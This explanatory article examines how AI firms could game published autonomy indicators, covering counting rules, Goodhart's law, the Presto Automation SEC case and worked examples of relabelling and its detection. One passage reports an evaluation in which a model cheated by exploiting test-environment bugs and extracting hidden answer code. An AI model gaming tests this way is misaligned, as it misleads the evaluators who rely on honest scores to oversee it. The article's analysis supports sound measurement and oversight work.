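# How firms could game the AI autonomy figures they disclose, and how to design figures that resist it

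## What AI autonomy indicators are and how a reported figure is built

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, uses a working definition of an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. An agent can take many steps towards a goal before a person looks at the result, though the number of steps and how closely anyone checks them vary widely between uses. An autonomy indicator is a published statistic meant to show how far an AI system acts without human direction or review. It may be a length of time, a share of work or a count of human interventions.

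Outsiders have the strongest interest in these figures when AI companies use agents for their own research and development (R&D), because that work produces the next generation of models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that automating this work could bring both the benefits of AI and its dangerous capabilities sooner. It could also widen the gap between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets, because a company with fewer human researchers has fewer people to catch errors. But automation might instead narrow that gap, because agents leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Existing data, mainly scores on test tasks, is not enough to settle the matter. Meanwhile, policymakers have to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement.

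Companies hold most of the relevant data. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, a set of 23 policy proposals for the United States, first calls for companies to publish information on trends and risks in automation, then for Congress to legislate on transparency. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that it and its competitors should have a duty to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Firms may therefore be required to report figures that they now disclose voluntarily.

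### The figures in circulation

The table below lists the main disclosures of 2026. The R&D Automation Index comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported the values. Google's share of AI-written code is an Alphabet figure that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic's share comes from its *When AI builds itself*.

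| Publisher and date | What the publisher counts | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Time for which its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops | Median about 45 seconds; 99.9th percentile up from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Single actions, by agents that customers run on Claude, with a human apparently involved in some way | 73% |
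| Anthropic, September 2026 | Share of its AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | 26% in August, under 1% in February |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Agent working time in its research organisation, in eight-hour days, per day of human work | 3.1 in mid-August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Successful agent tasks, of a size that would take a person 4–8 hours, with at least one human intervention | Over half, across six months |
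| Google, 2026 | New code that AI generated | 50% |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Code merged into its systems that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May |

Some of these figures are only loosely related to autonomy. An engineer who dictates a program function by function and one who asks for the whole program in a single sentence may both end up with entirely AI-written code. A high share is also compatible with close checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. The Decoder's headline, apparently about the same announcement, put the share at over 90%. A share of code can refer to lines, files or whole submissions, and neither headline specifies which.

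OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 needs similar care in interpretation because it adds up the hours of agents working in parallel. One researcher who keeps four agents busy for 6.2 hours each generates 24.8 hours of agent time, or 3.1 eight-hour days. The ratio would be the same whether the four agents did short tasks under constant supervision or were left alone all day.

### Five choices behind one figure

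Every autonomy indicator depends on five choices: the unit counted, the rule that sorts units into categories, the rater (the person or AI model that assigns each unit to a category), the population covered, and the statistic that summarises the result. Anthropic's 73% figure reflects all five.

Anthropic counted tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending a message, because it has no reliable way to link the separate requests of a customer's agent into one continuous piece of work. An agent that takes many steps therefore counts for more in the total than one that takes few. Suppose nine small deployments make ten tool calls each, all with a human involved, and one large deployment makes 90 with no human involved. A human is then involved in half of the tool calls (90 of 180) but in nine of the ten deployments. Both figures would be accurate, but a reader who mistook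 one for the other would badly misjudge how common unattended agents are.

The category rule was broad and counted any tool call where a human appeared to be in the loop "in some way". Anthropic acknowledges that human involvement is hard to define, since a record may contain the words of a person who is not steering anything, as when an agent moderates a user's message. A narrower rule, such as one requiring a person to have approved the action, would have produced the same share or a lower one.

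Claude was the rater. Anthropic's staff checked a selection of its classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes found involvement where there was none. The company therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. If one in ten of the positive classifications were wrong, the true share with human involvement would be about 66%.

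The sample held just under a million tool calls, drawn from traffic on Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on Claude. It left out agents that run on competitors' models. It included some security tests and other evaluations, which Anthropic could not separate from real use. Anthropic also could not observe what customers do afterwards, so an agent that looks unsupervised from the API may have a human reviewer further down the line. Missing these reviewers lowers the estimate of human oversight, while the rater's mistakes raise it, and nobody has published a measurement of the net effect.

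The choice of summary statistic matters because a single share hides variation between tasks. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, against 67% on the most complex, which are arguably the ones that matter most for oversight. The choice has even more effect on Anthropic's figures for the length of turns, where a turn runs from when an agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile over 45 minutes, a factor of about 60. A firm could truthfully quote the median to appear cautious or the 99.9th percentile to appear advanced.

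The 26% figure in the R&D Automation Index can be broken down the same way. The index applies a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, to what Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic concedes the field has no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

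### How far a counting rule can move a result

The clearest example of a category rule's effect comes from a related kind of measurement. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

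METR then had to decide how to score those attempts, and it published the result under each of three rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest, although the model and its recorded behaviour are identical in all three rows. An invented example shows why. Suppose that, of ten attempts at long tasks, three succeed honestly, four involve cheating and three fail. The success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If the tester discards the four cheating attempts, it is three out of six, or 50%. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls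 to one half, a few disputed attempts at the longest tasks can shift it greatly. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and R&D tasks, which makes the largest value hard to accept. Cheating rates may also depend on how the tester words the instructions. Still, readers who have all three values can see how much the result depends on the rule, which they could not do if a company published only one value and left out the rule.

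A time horizon measures what a model can do, whereas an autonomy indicator measures how it is used. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) rightly warns that a time horizon is not a measure of continuous runtime. A horizon of 11.3 hours means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that would take a person that long. The model may need far less time, and its users may never leave it alone for more than a few minutes. Anthropic draws this contrast for its model Claude Opus 4.5. METR put the model's horizon at nearly five hours of human work, while even the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Both figures can be right, so neither can be used to check the other.

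### What happens when a measure becomes a target

METR had no stake in which value came out highest, but companies that publish autonomy indicators may well have one. Social scientists have studied for half a century what tends to happen to a statistic when the people reporting it have a stake in its value. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated the best-known result in 1975. Central banks in several countries had tried to control inflation by targeting measures that had previously had a stable relationship with it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became the target. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target,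 it ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, reached a related conclusion in the same decade. He argued that when a society leans more heavily on a number to make decisions, people face stronger pressure to falsify it, and the number becomes more likely to warp the activity it was supposed to measure. Goodhart's law describes how a statistic stops tracking what it used to track, and Campbell added that the activity itself is damaged. For example, if staff click through approvals all day to keep the reported share of supervised work high, the figure is misleading and, worse, the clicking uses up attention that real supervision needs.

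Neither law requires bad faith. Thomas and Uminsky describe a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that lists four ways a proxy can fail, only one of which is deliberate manipulation of the measure. A proxy can also drift from its goal without anyone manipulating it. For example, Anthropic points out that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, which shortens its turns even though the agent is no less independent.

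### Four causes of a changed figure

Here, gaming means moving a reported figure in the desired direction without the corresponding change in what it is meant to measure. Gaming is hard to detect from outside because the same figure can be reached in different ways. Suppose a company sorts 1,000 research tasks and finds that AI led 260 of them, or 26%, and its next report gives 20%. The drop could have happened in at least four ways.

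Researchers may really have taken closer control of 60 tasks, which leaves 200 out of 1,000. A real change can also come from a new mix of work, even if no individual user changes habits. Anthropic's longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, and the company suspects that one of the reasons was a different mix of work, brought in by a user base that had doubled within weeks.

The change may have been an honest revision. The company added 300 tasks from teams that hardly use agents, and 260 out of 1,300 is also 20%. If it discloses the addition and recalculates the earlier figure on the same basis, both figures are 20% and the apparent fall disappears. Such revisions are to be expected. Anthropic calls its index a prototype, according to Mint, and OpenAI states that its usage data covers most but not all of its agents because the tools change so quickly.

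The company may instead have relabelled the work, which means changing the category it is counted in without changing how it is done. Here the company moves 60 tasks from delegated work, which the AI completes mostly on its own from a high-level request, to collaborative work, in which a human directs the AI closely and makes the decisions along the way.

The remaining possibility is that the company redesigned its product to lower the figure. Its agent software now stops at a set point and waits for a click, so 60 tasks gain a recorded human step and no longer count as "AI-led" under the existing rule. This is harder to catch than relabelling. An auditor can detect relabelling by applying the old rule to a sample of tasks, but here the logs contain real clicks, so the auditor has to find out what the person looked at before clicking.

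England's health service in the 2000s offers an analogy for both kinds of gaming. Thomas and Uminsky summarise research by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood on hospitals under pressure to meet waiting-time targets for emergency departments. Some hospitals relabelled, putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Others redesigned the service around the target, keeping patients queuing in ambulances or cancelling scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen in under four hours, but a survey of patients put the figure at 69%. The discrepancy came to light because there was a second source that the hospitals did not control.

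### What direct evidence exists

There is no known case of an AI laboratory gaming an autonomy indicator. This is only weak evidence that laboratories have not done so, because the indicators are new, several have appeared only once, and few outsiders have had access to the records behind them. The cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol does not count as a case, because the model exploited a test rather than the developer manipulating a statistic.

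The limited outside scrutiny that exists is mildly reassuring about presentation but much less so about verifiability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, records no issues with how the company presented the available evidence. METR did recommend improving the staff surveys on model use by changing the framing, enlarging the sample and offering more granular response options. However, the review concerned a risk report and predates the R&D Automation Index.

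Later in the year, Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the main finding, that the company was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. But most of the evidence that METR found most informative is blacked out in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. They leave the public relying on METR's word instead of the company's, though redaction is not gaming and the reason for it may be good.

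Some evidence also points away from manipulation. Anthropic volunteered that its estimates of human involvement are probably too high. OpenAI reported that over half of its agents' successful longer tasks had needed a person to step in, and it did so in the same post that announced its "automated research intern", a system for well-defined research tasks under human direction. Companies trying to flatter themselves could have left out both the caveat and the finding. These disclosures don't show whether companies would be as candid once a regulator had attached a threshold to the number, and the available evidence on that comes from other industries.

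## When a firm gains from a lower figure and when from a higher one

Before checking a disclosed figure for gaming, a reader needs to know whether the company would gain from a lower or a higher one. A company that hopes to stay below a regulatory threshold has a reason to make its AI look closely supervised, and a company selling an agent has a reason to make it look independent, though many companies have both reasons at once.

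### Pressure in both directions

A lower figure helps a company with regulators, courts and a worried public. If a law requires outside review once AI leads a certain share of research, a company that reports less than that share avoids the expense. After an accident, a company can defend itself more easily if its records show that a person was directing the agent. The sums at stake may be large, since Anthropic told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too great to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Public concern can also give a company a reason to report a lower figure. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, linked the release of the 26% figure to growing concern that AI could improve itself beyond human control.

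A higher figure helps a firm with customers and investors. An agent saves a customer little if staff have to watch it all day. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that competition pushes companies to use agents whose work nobody has verified, because the companies keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. They base this on a theoretical model, not on observed company behaviour. They also expect AI companies to sell finished outcomes instead of software. A company that does this keeps more of the price when fewer of its own staff have to step in.

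Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering (IPO), which became public in October 2026, shows both pressures. Its 93 pages of risks, as counted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, include the risk that the company's models behave in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Anthropic also says in the filing that businesses have adopted Claude faster than any other technology in history. In a close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic plays down the danger. Investors are therefore paying partly for the same greater independence that Anthropic warns them about.

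A company can choose the figure that suits each audience without lying. Mint reports that Anthropic found AI either collaborates on or leads more than 90% of its AI R&D work, leads 26% of it, and is fully autonomous in none of the areas measured. A company with these results could quote "over 90%" in a sales presentation and "none" in a letter to a regulator, and both would be accurate. Anthropic published the three results together, which makes selective quoting easy to spot, but others can still garble them when repeating them. Ghaffary writes that Claude leads 26% of the work and "also collaborates" on about 90%, which would add up to 116%. The 90% already includes the 26%, so collaboration alone accounts for roughly 64%.

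Comparing a company's statements to different audiences about the same period can show whether it counted the same thing in each.

### Presto Automation

The best-documented case of a company overstating an autonomy indicator is that of Presto Automation, a Californian restaurant-technology company that sold Presto Voice, a system for taking drive-through orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the company with the order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

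In investor presentations between January 2022 and January 2023, Presto reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants. In the last of these presentations, it also claimed that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. Presto went further in five registration statements from October 2022 to May 2023, saying that the product eliminated human order taking.

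In September 2022, Presto began to install the version that ran on its own technology. Software turned the customer's speech into text, off-site workers in countries including the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order, and software then spoke the confirmation to the customer. A person had to step in on every order. Presto began to pilot a more advanced version in June 2023, but people still entered about 70% of its orders.

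The published rates looked so high because Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. If 100 customers order and restaurant staff step in four times, the non-intervention rate under this rule is 96%, even if off-site workers entered all 100 orders. Counting those workers' interventions as well would make the rate zero. Presto later disclosed that even the rate under its rule averaged 85% across the restaurants using its own technology and reached 95% at only some of them. The 95% to 99% rates came from restaurants using another company's technology. While Presto had only that supplier's units in service, the supplier also provided the data, and Presto did not verify it independently.

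Several Presto executives saw that its automation claims were misleading. In October 2022 one told colleagues not to use the term "automation rate" with customers because it implied no supervision. In January 2023 another objected that investors were hearing of over 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans". Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus?* found that in August 2023 the company was still claiming to take over 95% of orders "without any human intervention", though the SEC did not cite that statement in its order. Presto corrected the record in two steps between October and December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. It first disclosed that over 70% of orders required a human agent, then explained that this figure applied only to the few pilot locations and that the share was 100% at most others.

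Presto received about $49.8 million from the share sale that accompanied its merger and stock-market listing in September 2022, and raised about $9.5 million more in May 2023. The SEC (2025) says it imposed no civil penalty because the company had cooperated and taken remedial steps. Presto agreed to a cease-and-desist order without admitting or denying the findings. One of the provisions the SEC applied requires only negligence, so the order does not establish that Presto intended to deceive anyone.

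Presto's investors should have asked which humans its figure counted, and the same question applies to any claim about human involvement. Although Presto's figure concerned fast-food orders rather than research, a laboratory developing frontier models could obtain a high autonomy figure in the same way, by leaving out contractors or reviewers in another department. It could obtain a low one by counting anyone who had touched the work at any stage.

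### When a figure goes wrong without anyone cheating

Presto's rates were misleading because of a choice people made. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, three of which need no intent to mislead. It calls the person who relies on the measure the "regulator", a role that a manager or a customer can also fill.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with an autonomy indicator | Intent required? |
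|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an extreme value also selects for measurement error | A customer picks the agent with the highest reported autonomy, which probably also had a favourable error | No |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values | Longer turns usually suggest more independence, but a 40-hour turn may be an agent waiting for a computation | No |
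| Causal | The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal | A manager notices that careful teams log more approvals and orders every team to log one per task | No |
| Adversarial | Someone with different goals responds to the measure | A company relabels tasks to stay below a threshold | Yes |

The regressional variant is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. If AI leads 25% of the work at each of ten companies, and each company's measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest of the ten reported figures will average about 29.6%. Anyone who treats that company as the most automated is mistaken, even though all ten reported honestly.

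The party with different goals in the adversarial variant need not be hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which the authorities offered a bounty on dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A party of this kind can also exploit the other three mechanisms. Suppose AI leads 28% of a company's work and its AI rater makes independent errors of the same size as before each time it runs. If the company runs the rater five times and publishes the lowest result, it will report about 24.5% on average without any employee falsifying a label.

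The harm from pursuing an imperfect measure depends partly on how large its errors can get. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model a measure M as a goal G plus an error, and ask what happens to G when someone selects for ever higher values of M. In the best case, M remains informative and G rises to its maximum. In the benign case, M and G are no longer correlated among the top values, but G still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, G stays below its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

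If G and the error both follow a normal distribution and G varies more, selecting for a high M still raises G, though G rises less than M does. For example, if G has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, selecting for M above a high value *m* yields an average G of about 0.8*m*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already shown that when errors are occasionally enormous, the highest values of M may go with lower values of G. Majka and El-Mhamdi work through a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where G is small. For one choice of parameters, average G is about 1/*m*², so it drops from 1 with no selection to 0.01 when *m* is 10.

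A rater's mistakes across thousands of separate tasks resemble the harmless kind of error, because each one barely changes the total. A choice of definition is closer to the harmful kind. Presto turned a rate of zero into a reported rate above 95% by deciding who counted as human. The comparison is loose, since a percentage cannot grow without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi also left adversarial players out of their model, so it describes honest pursuit of a flawed measure and probably understates what a determined company could do.

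### What happens to the work nobody counts

Economics has a counterpart to Campbell's warning that pressure on a figure damages the activity itself. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. In their main case, the strain on the worker depends only on the total attention given to all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the rest. Their examples include teachers paid by test scores, who may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and factory workers paid by the piece, who may produce more goods of lower quality.

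They find that the harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even when good measures of output are available and workers respond strongly to incentives.

Human oversight of AI is exposed to this problem because approvals are easier to count than careful examination. A team with 100 hours a week to supervise agents might spend 20 hours on 1,200 one-minute approvals and 80 hours on 80 in-depth reviews. If management then made the number of approvals a target, the team could triple the reported figure to 3,600, but this would take 60 hours and halve the number of in-depth reviews, the more valuable work, to 40.

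The effect depends on both tasks competing for the same hours, and it would be smaller if logging approvals made the in-depth reviews faster. As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another. Here that would mean a separate review team whose performance does not depend on the approval count.

### A worked payoff

Whether deliberate gaming pays depends on the company's gain, the cost of the change and the chance of being caught. Under an invented rule, a regulator reviews any company that reports more than 25% AI-led research. One company, where AI leads 28% of the research, values avoiding the review at $20 million. Relabelling costs it $1 million per percentage point, so reaching 25% costs $3 million. If the regulator detects the relabelling, the penalty is $50 million.

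| Chance of detection | Value of avoiding review | Cost of relabelling | Expected penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20m | $3m | $10m | $7m gain |
| 34% | $20m | $3m | $17m | Break-even |
| 40% | $20m | $3m | $20m | $3m loss |

This assumes that the company keeps the $20 million even if the regulator catches it, for instance because the product that the review would have delayed is already on sale. If the company had to undergo the review after all and lost that money, the break-even chance of detection would fall to about 24%. The size of the penalty matters as much as the chance of detection. With no fine, as in Presto's case, relabelling would net $17 million whatever the chance of detection, before any losses from lawsuits or damage to the company's reputation. At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $85 million to make relabelling unprofitable.

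The example ignores the fact that many employees would refuse to relabel work or would report it, but it still shows which companies would be most tempted. At a 20% chance of detection, a company with a true share of 26% would net $9 million, one at 35% would break even and one at 40% would lose $5 million. A company at 24% would have nothing to gain. In practice, companies close to the line probably have an even greater advantage, because relabeling fewer tasks leaves less for an auditor to find.

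A threshold concentrates the temptation in this way because the reward comes only from crossing it. The company at 28% gains the $20 million only when it reaches 25%, so moving to 27% or 26% is worth nothing. If the fee were $0.5 million for each point of AI-led work, relabelling a point would cost every company more than it saved, though a fee of $2 million per point could tempt all of them. Where companies want a higher figure, as when a customer buys only agents that complete 95% of tasks alone, those just below the line are tempted. An unusual number of values on the favourable side of a threshold is therefore a warning sign, as seen with hospital and ambulance targets.

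### Do voluntary publishers have a reason to game?

Anthropic and OpenAI may have had reasons to game the figures they published in 2026, even though publication was voluntary and no regulator had set a threshold for them. Anthropic's stated reasons for publishing are public-spirited. It wrote that its measurements give the public, third parties and governments better visibility into AI development. *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes, quotes the company as wanting to narrow the gap between what leading laboratories know and what the public knows, and hoping to set an example.

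These reasons may be sincere, but a company that chooses to publish a figure may still gain from it. Presto also chose to advertise its non-intervention rate. Anthropic had an IPO ahead and a policy argument to support. Days before it released the index, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and the steep rise in the index since February makes that call look more urgent. A publisher that wants the public to be alarmed can therefore gain from a higher figure. There is no evidence that either motive affected the index.

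Anthropic also said it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of frontier AI development, presumably because the work itself would change. For example, laboratories might delegate less research to AI. Such an agreement would also give each company a reason to report a lower figure, and a public that already expected a fall would be less likely to ask whether relabelling had caused it.

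Compulsory disclosure could give companies more reason to manipulate their figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the information on automated AI R&D as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". While disclosure is voluntary, a company with an awkward figure need not manipulate it, because it can publish something else or stop publishing. A legal duty to disclose would remove that option and could attach penalties to false statements. But if the law also tied reviews or limits to the figure, companies that would once have stayed silent would have to accept those consequences or find a way to change the figure.

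A firm's figures can have consequences for it even without a law. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish promising a report on where Anthropic stands against its own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, alongside an analysis of how fast its AI is progressing. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor the metrics from inside the company. In the worked example, if such access raised the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, a $7 million gain from relabelling would become a $3 million loss.

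## Checking whether delegated work has been labelled as collaboration

Relabelling delegated work as collaboration is probably the easiest way to change an autonomy indicator, because a company can do it without changing its product or how anyone works. A company can also relabel work in good faith. People and AI systems share many tasks in ways that don't fit neatly into any category, so someone has to decide where to draw the line between collaboration and delegation. Anthropic publishes figures under two schemes, one for its customers' use of Claude and one for its own research. Under either scheme, a defensible decision about borderline cases can change the result by several percentage points.

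### Five modes in two groups

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for and how they work with it. A Claude model reads a sample of conversations and assigns each to a mode. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) defines five modes and sorts them into two groups, automation and augmentation.

| Mode | What the user does | Group |
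|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, which Claude completes with minimal back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Automates a task and gives Claude feedback as needed | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works on a task together with Claude over several rounds | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude for feedback on the user's own work | Augmentation |

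Feedback loops are hard to tell apart from task iteration. Suppose a user asks for a sales report, reads the draft, asks for a breakdown by region and accepts the second version. The user may have been correcting an otherwise automated task or working on the report jointly with Claude, and the transcript would look the same in either case. In Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, called the distinctions between delegating a task and going back and forth over it "subtle and emerging right now".

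*The Anthropic Economic Index report* of January 2026 (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues) kept the same scheme, so readers can work out how a different grouping would have changed a year of results. The table covers conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The share of feedback loops is calculated by subtracting the share of directive conversations from that of all automation, so rounding may put it off by a percentage point.

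| Sample | Published automation / augmentation | Feedback loops | Automation / augmentation with feedback loops moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% / 56% | 14% | 27% / 70% |
| August 2025 | 49% / 47% | 10% | 39% / 57% |
| November 2025 | 45% / 52% | 13% | 32% / 65% |

The September 2025 report noted that automation had exceeded augmentation for the first time. If feedback loops had been counted as augmentation, augmentation would have led by 18 points. The rise in directive conversations from 27% to 39% is the more robust finding because it would have appeared under either grouping.

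The starting figures depend on which conversations are counted. Axios reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation from the first index report, while Appel and colleagues now give 56% and 41% for that period. The earlier figures add up to 100%, so the first report probably left out conversations that fitted neither group.

Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the grouping to make itself look better. It releases the breakdown by mode, so anyone who disagrees with the grouping can regroup the data. But readers can't tell from the breakdown whether the rater put individual conversations in the wrong mode.

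### The line between "collaborates" and "leads"

The R&D Automation Index, which covers Anthropic's own research, uses a scale that Epoch AI designed for a different purpose. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of over sixty tasks that make up AI research, modelled on a database of American occupations. Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it they thought current AI automates. They called the ratings "quite subjective" and invited others to develop better methods.

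At AL0, AI adds nothing; at AL1, it is occasionally convenient; and at AL2, it speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly drives. At AL5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. The boundary that matters most for relabelling is between AL3 ("collaborates") and AL4 ("leads"). At AL3, AI does "large chunks under close human direction", while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together. At AL4, AI completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

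Several of these words leave room for choice.

| Wording at AL3 | Wording at AL4 | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| "large chunks" | "most of the task" | Which applies when AI does 70% of the work? |
| "close human direction" | "supervises" | How often can a supervisor step in before supervision becomes close direction? |
| "makes calls" | "course-corrects" | If a person rejects the agent's plan and picks another, is that a decision or a correction? |
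| (none) | "high-level ask" | Is a three-page specification still high-level? |

The scale also combines how much of the work AI does with how closely a person directs it, and a session can rate differently on each. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do and what counts as done, while execution decisions included matters such as which files to change. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A rater could therefore rate a typical session AL3 by giving more weight to planning, or AL4 by giving more weight to execution.

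The share of work that AI leads also depends on how finely a firm divides the work into tasks. Suppose an agent writes the code for an experiment, starts it, monitors it and plots the results, and a researcher then decides what the results mean and what to try next. A firm that counts all this as one task could rate it AL3 because a person still makes the important decision. If the firm splits it into five tasks, it could rate four at AL4 and one lower, and report that AI leads 80% of the work. Epoch AI tried to split tasks whose parts AI might automate at very different times, but accepts that others could choose a different level of detail.

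### How Anthropic builds its research index

According to *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic*, an article on the Argentine business news site iProfesional, Anthropic examined about 15,000 tasks that its staff and AI carried out in July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories and used Claude models to do the rating. Of these categories, 378 were specific tasks and the other 164 were presumably broader headings.

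In the August results, 26% of the work was at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, and over 90% was at AL3 or above. iProfesional describes the 90% as work with some degree of AI involvement, but that description would also cover AL1 and AL2, so the share with any AI involvement is at least as high as the share at AL3 or above.

Any index of this kind also needs a weighting, which can matter as much as the ratings. Suppose a laboratory completes 90 bug fixes of one hour each, all at AL4, and ten experiments of 40 hours each, all at AL3. AI leads 90% of the work if every task counts equally, 18% if tasks are weighted by hours, and 50% if the two types of work count equally. A company could switch between these figures without re-rating any task, so readers need to know which weighting a company uses before comparing its index with another's.

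### What relabelling would do to the index

If Anthropic re-rated a quarter of its AL4 work as AL3, the headline figure would fall from 26% to 19.5%, and the AL3 share would rise from roughly 64% to 70.5%. The share at AL3 or above would stay the same because it includes both levels. A stable "over 90%" therefore doesn't show that the headline figure is accurate.

Re-rating only 25 of the 378 specific tasks would be enough to do this, if the tasks counted equally and each had one rating. Each task would then be worth about 0.26 percentage points.

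A company that wanted a higher figure could get one even more easily, because there is much more AL3 work to relabel. Moving a tenth of it up to AL4 would raise the headline figure from 26% to about 32%. A slightly generous rater could therefore change the figure as much as a deliberate policy could.

Outsiders cannot detect relabelling from the shares alone, but they may detect it using measures that do not depend on the labels. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude took about eight actions per turn when users kept over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. If a company's "AI-led" share fell while actions per human instruction kept rising, the company would need to explain the mismatch. The cause could be innocent, such as a new model that breaks the same work into smaller actions.

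### Why shares of AI-written code are hard to compare

The share of code that AI writes is open to similar disputes, because a company needs a rule for deciding whether a person or an AI wrote each line, especially when an engineer edits the AI's code.

Google published one such rule in *AI in software engineering at Google* (2024). The rule divided the characters that programmers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones they typed themselves. The total excluded copied and pasted text. This suited code completion, in which software proposes the next few words or lines as a programmer types, but it fits less well when an agent writes whole files. Google may have changed the rule since.

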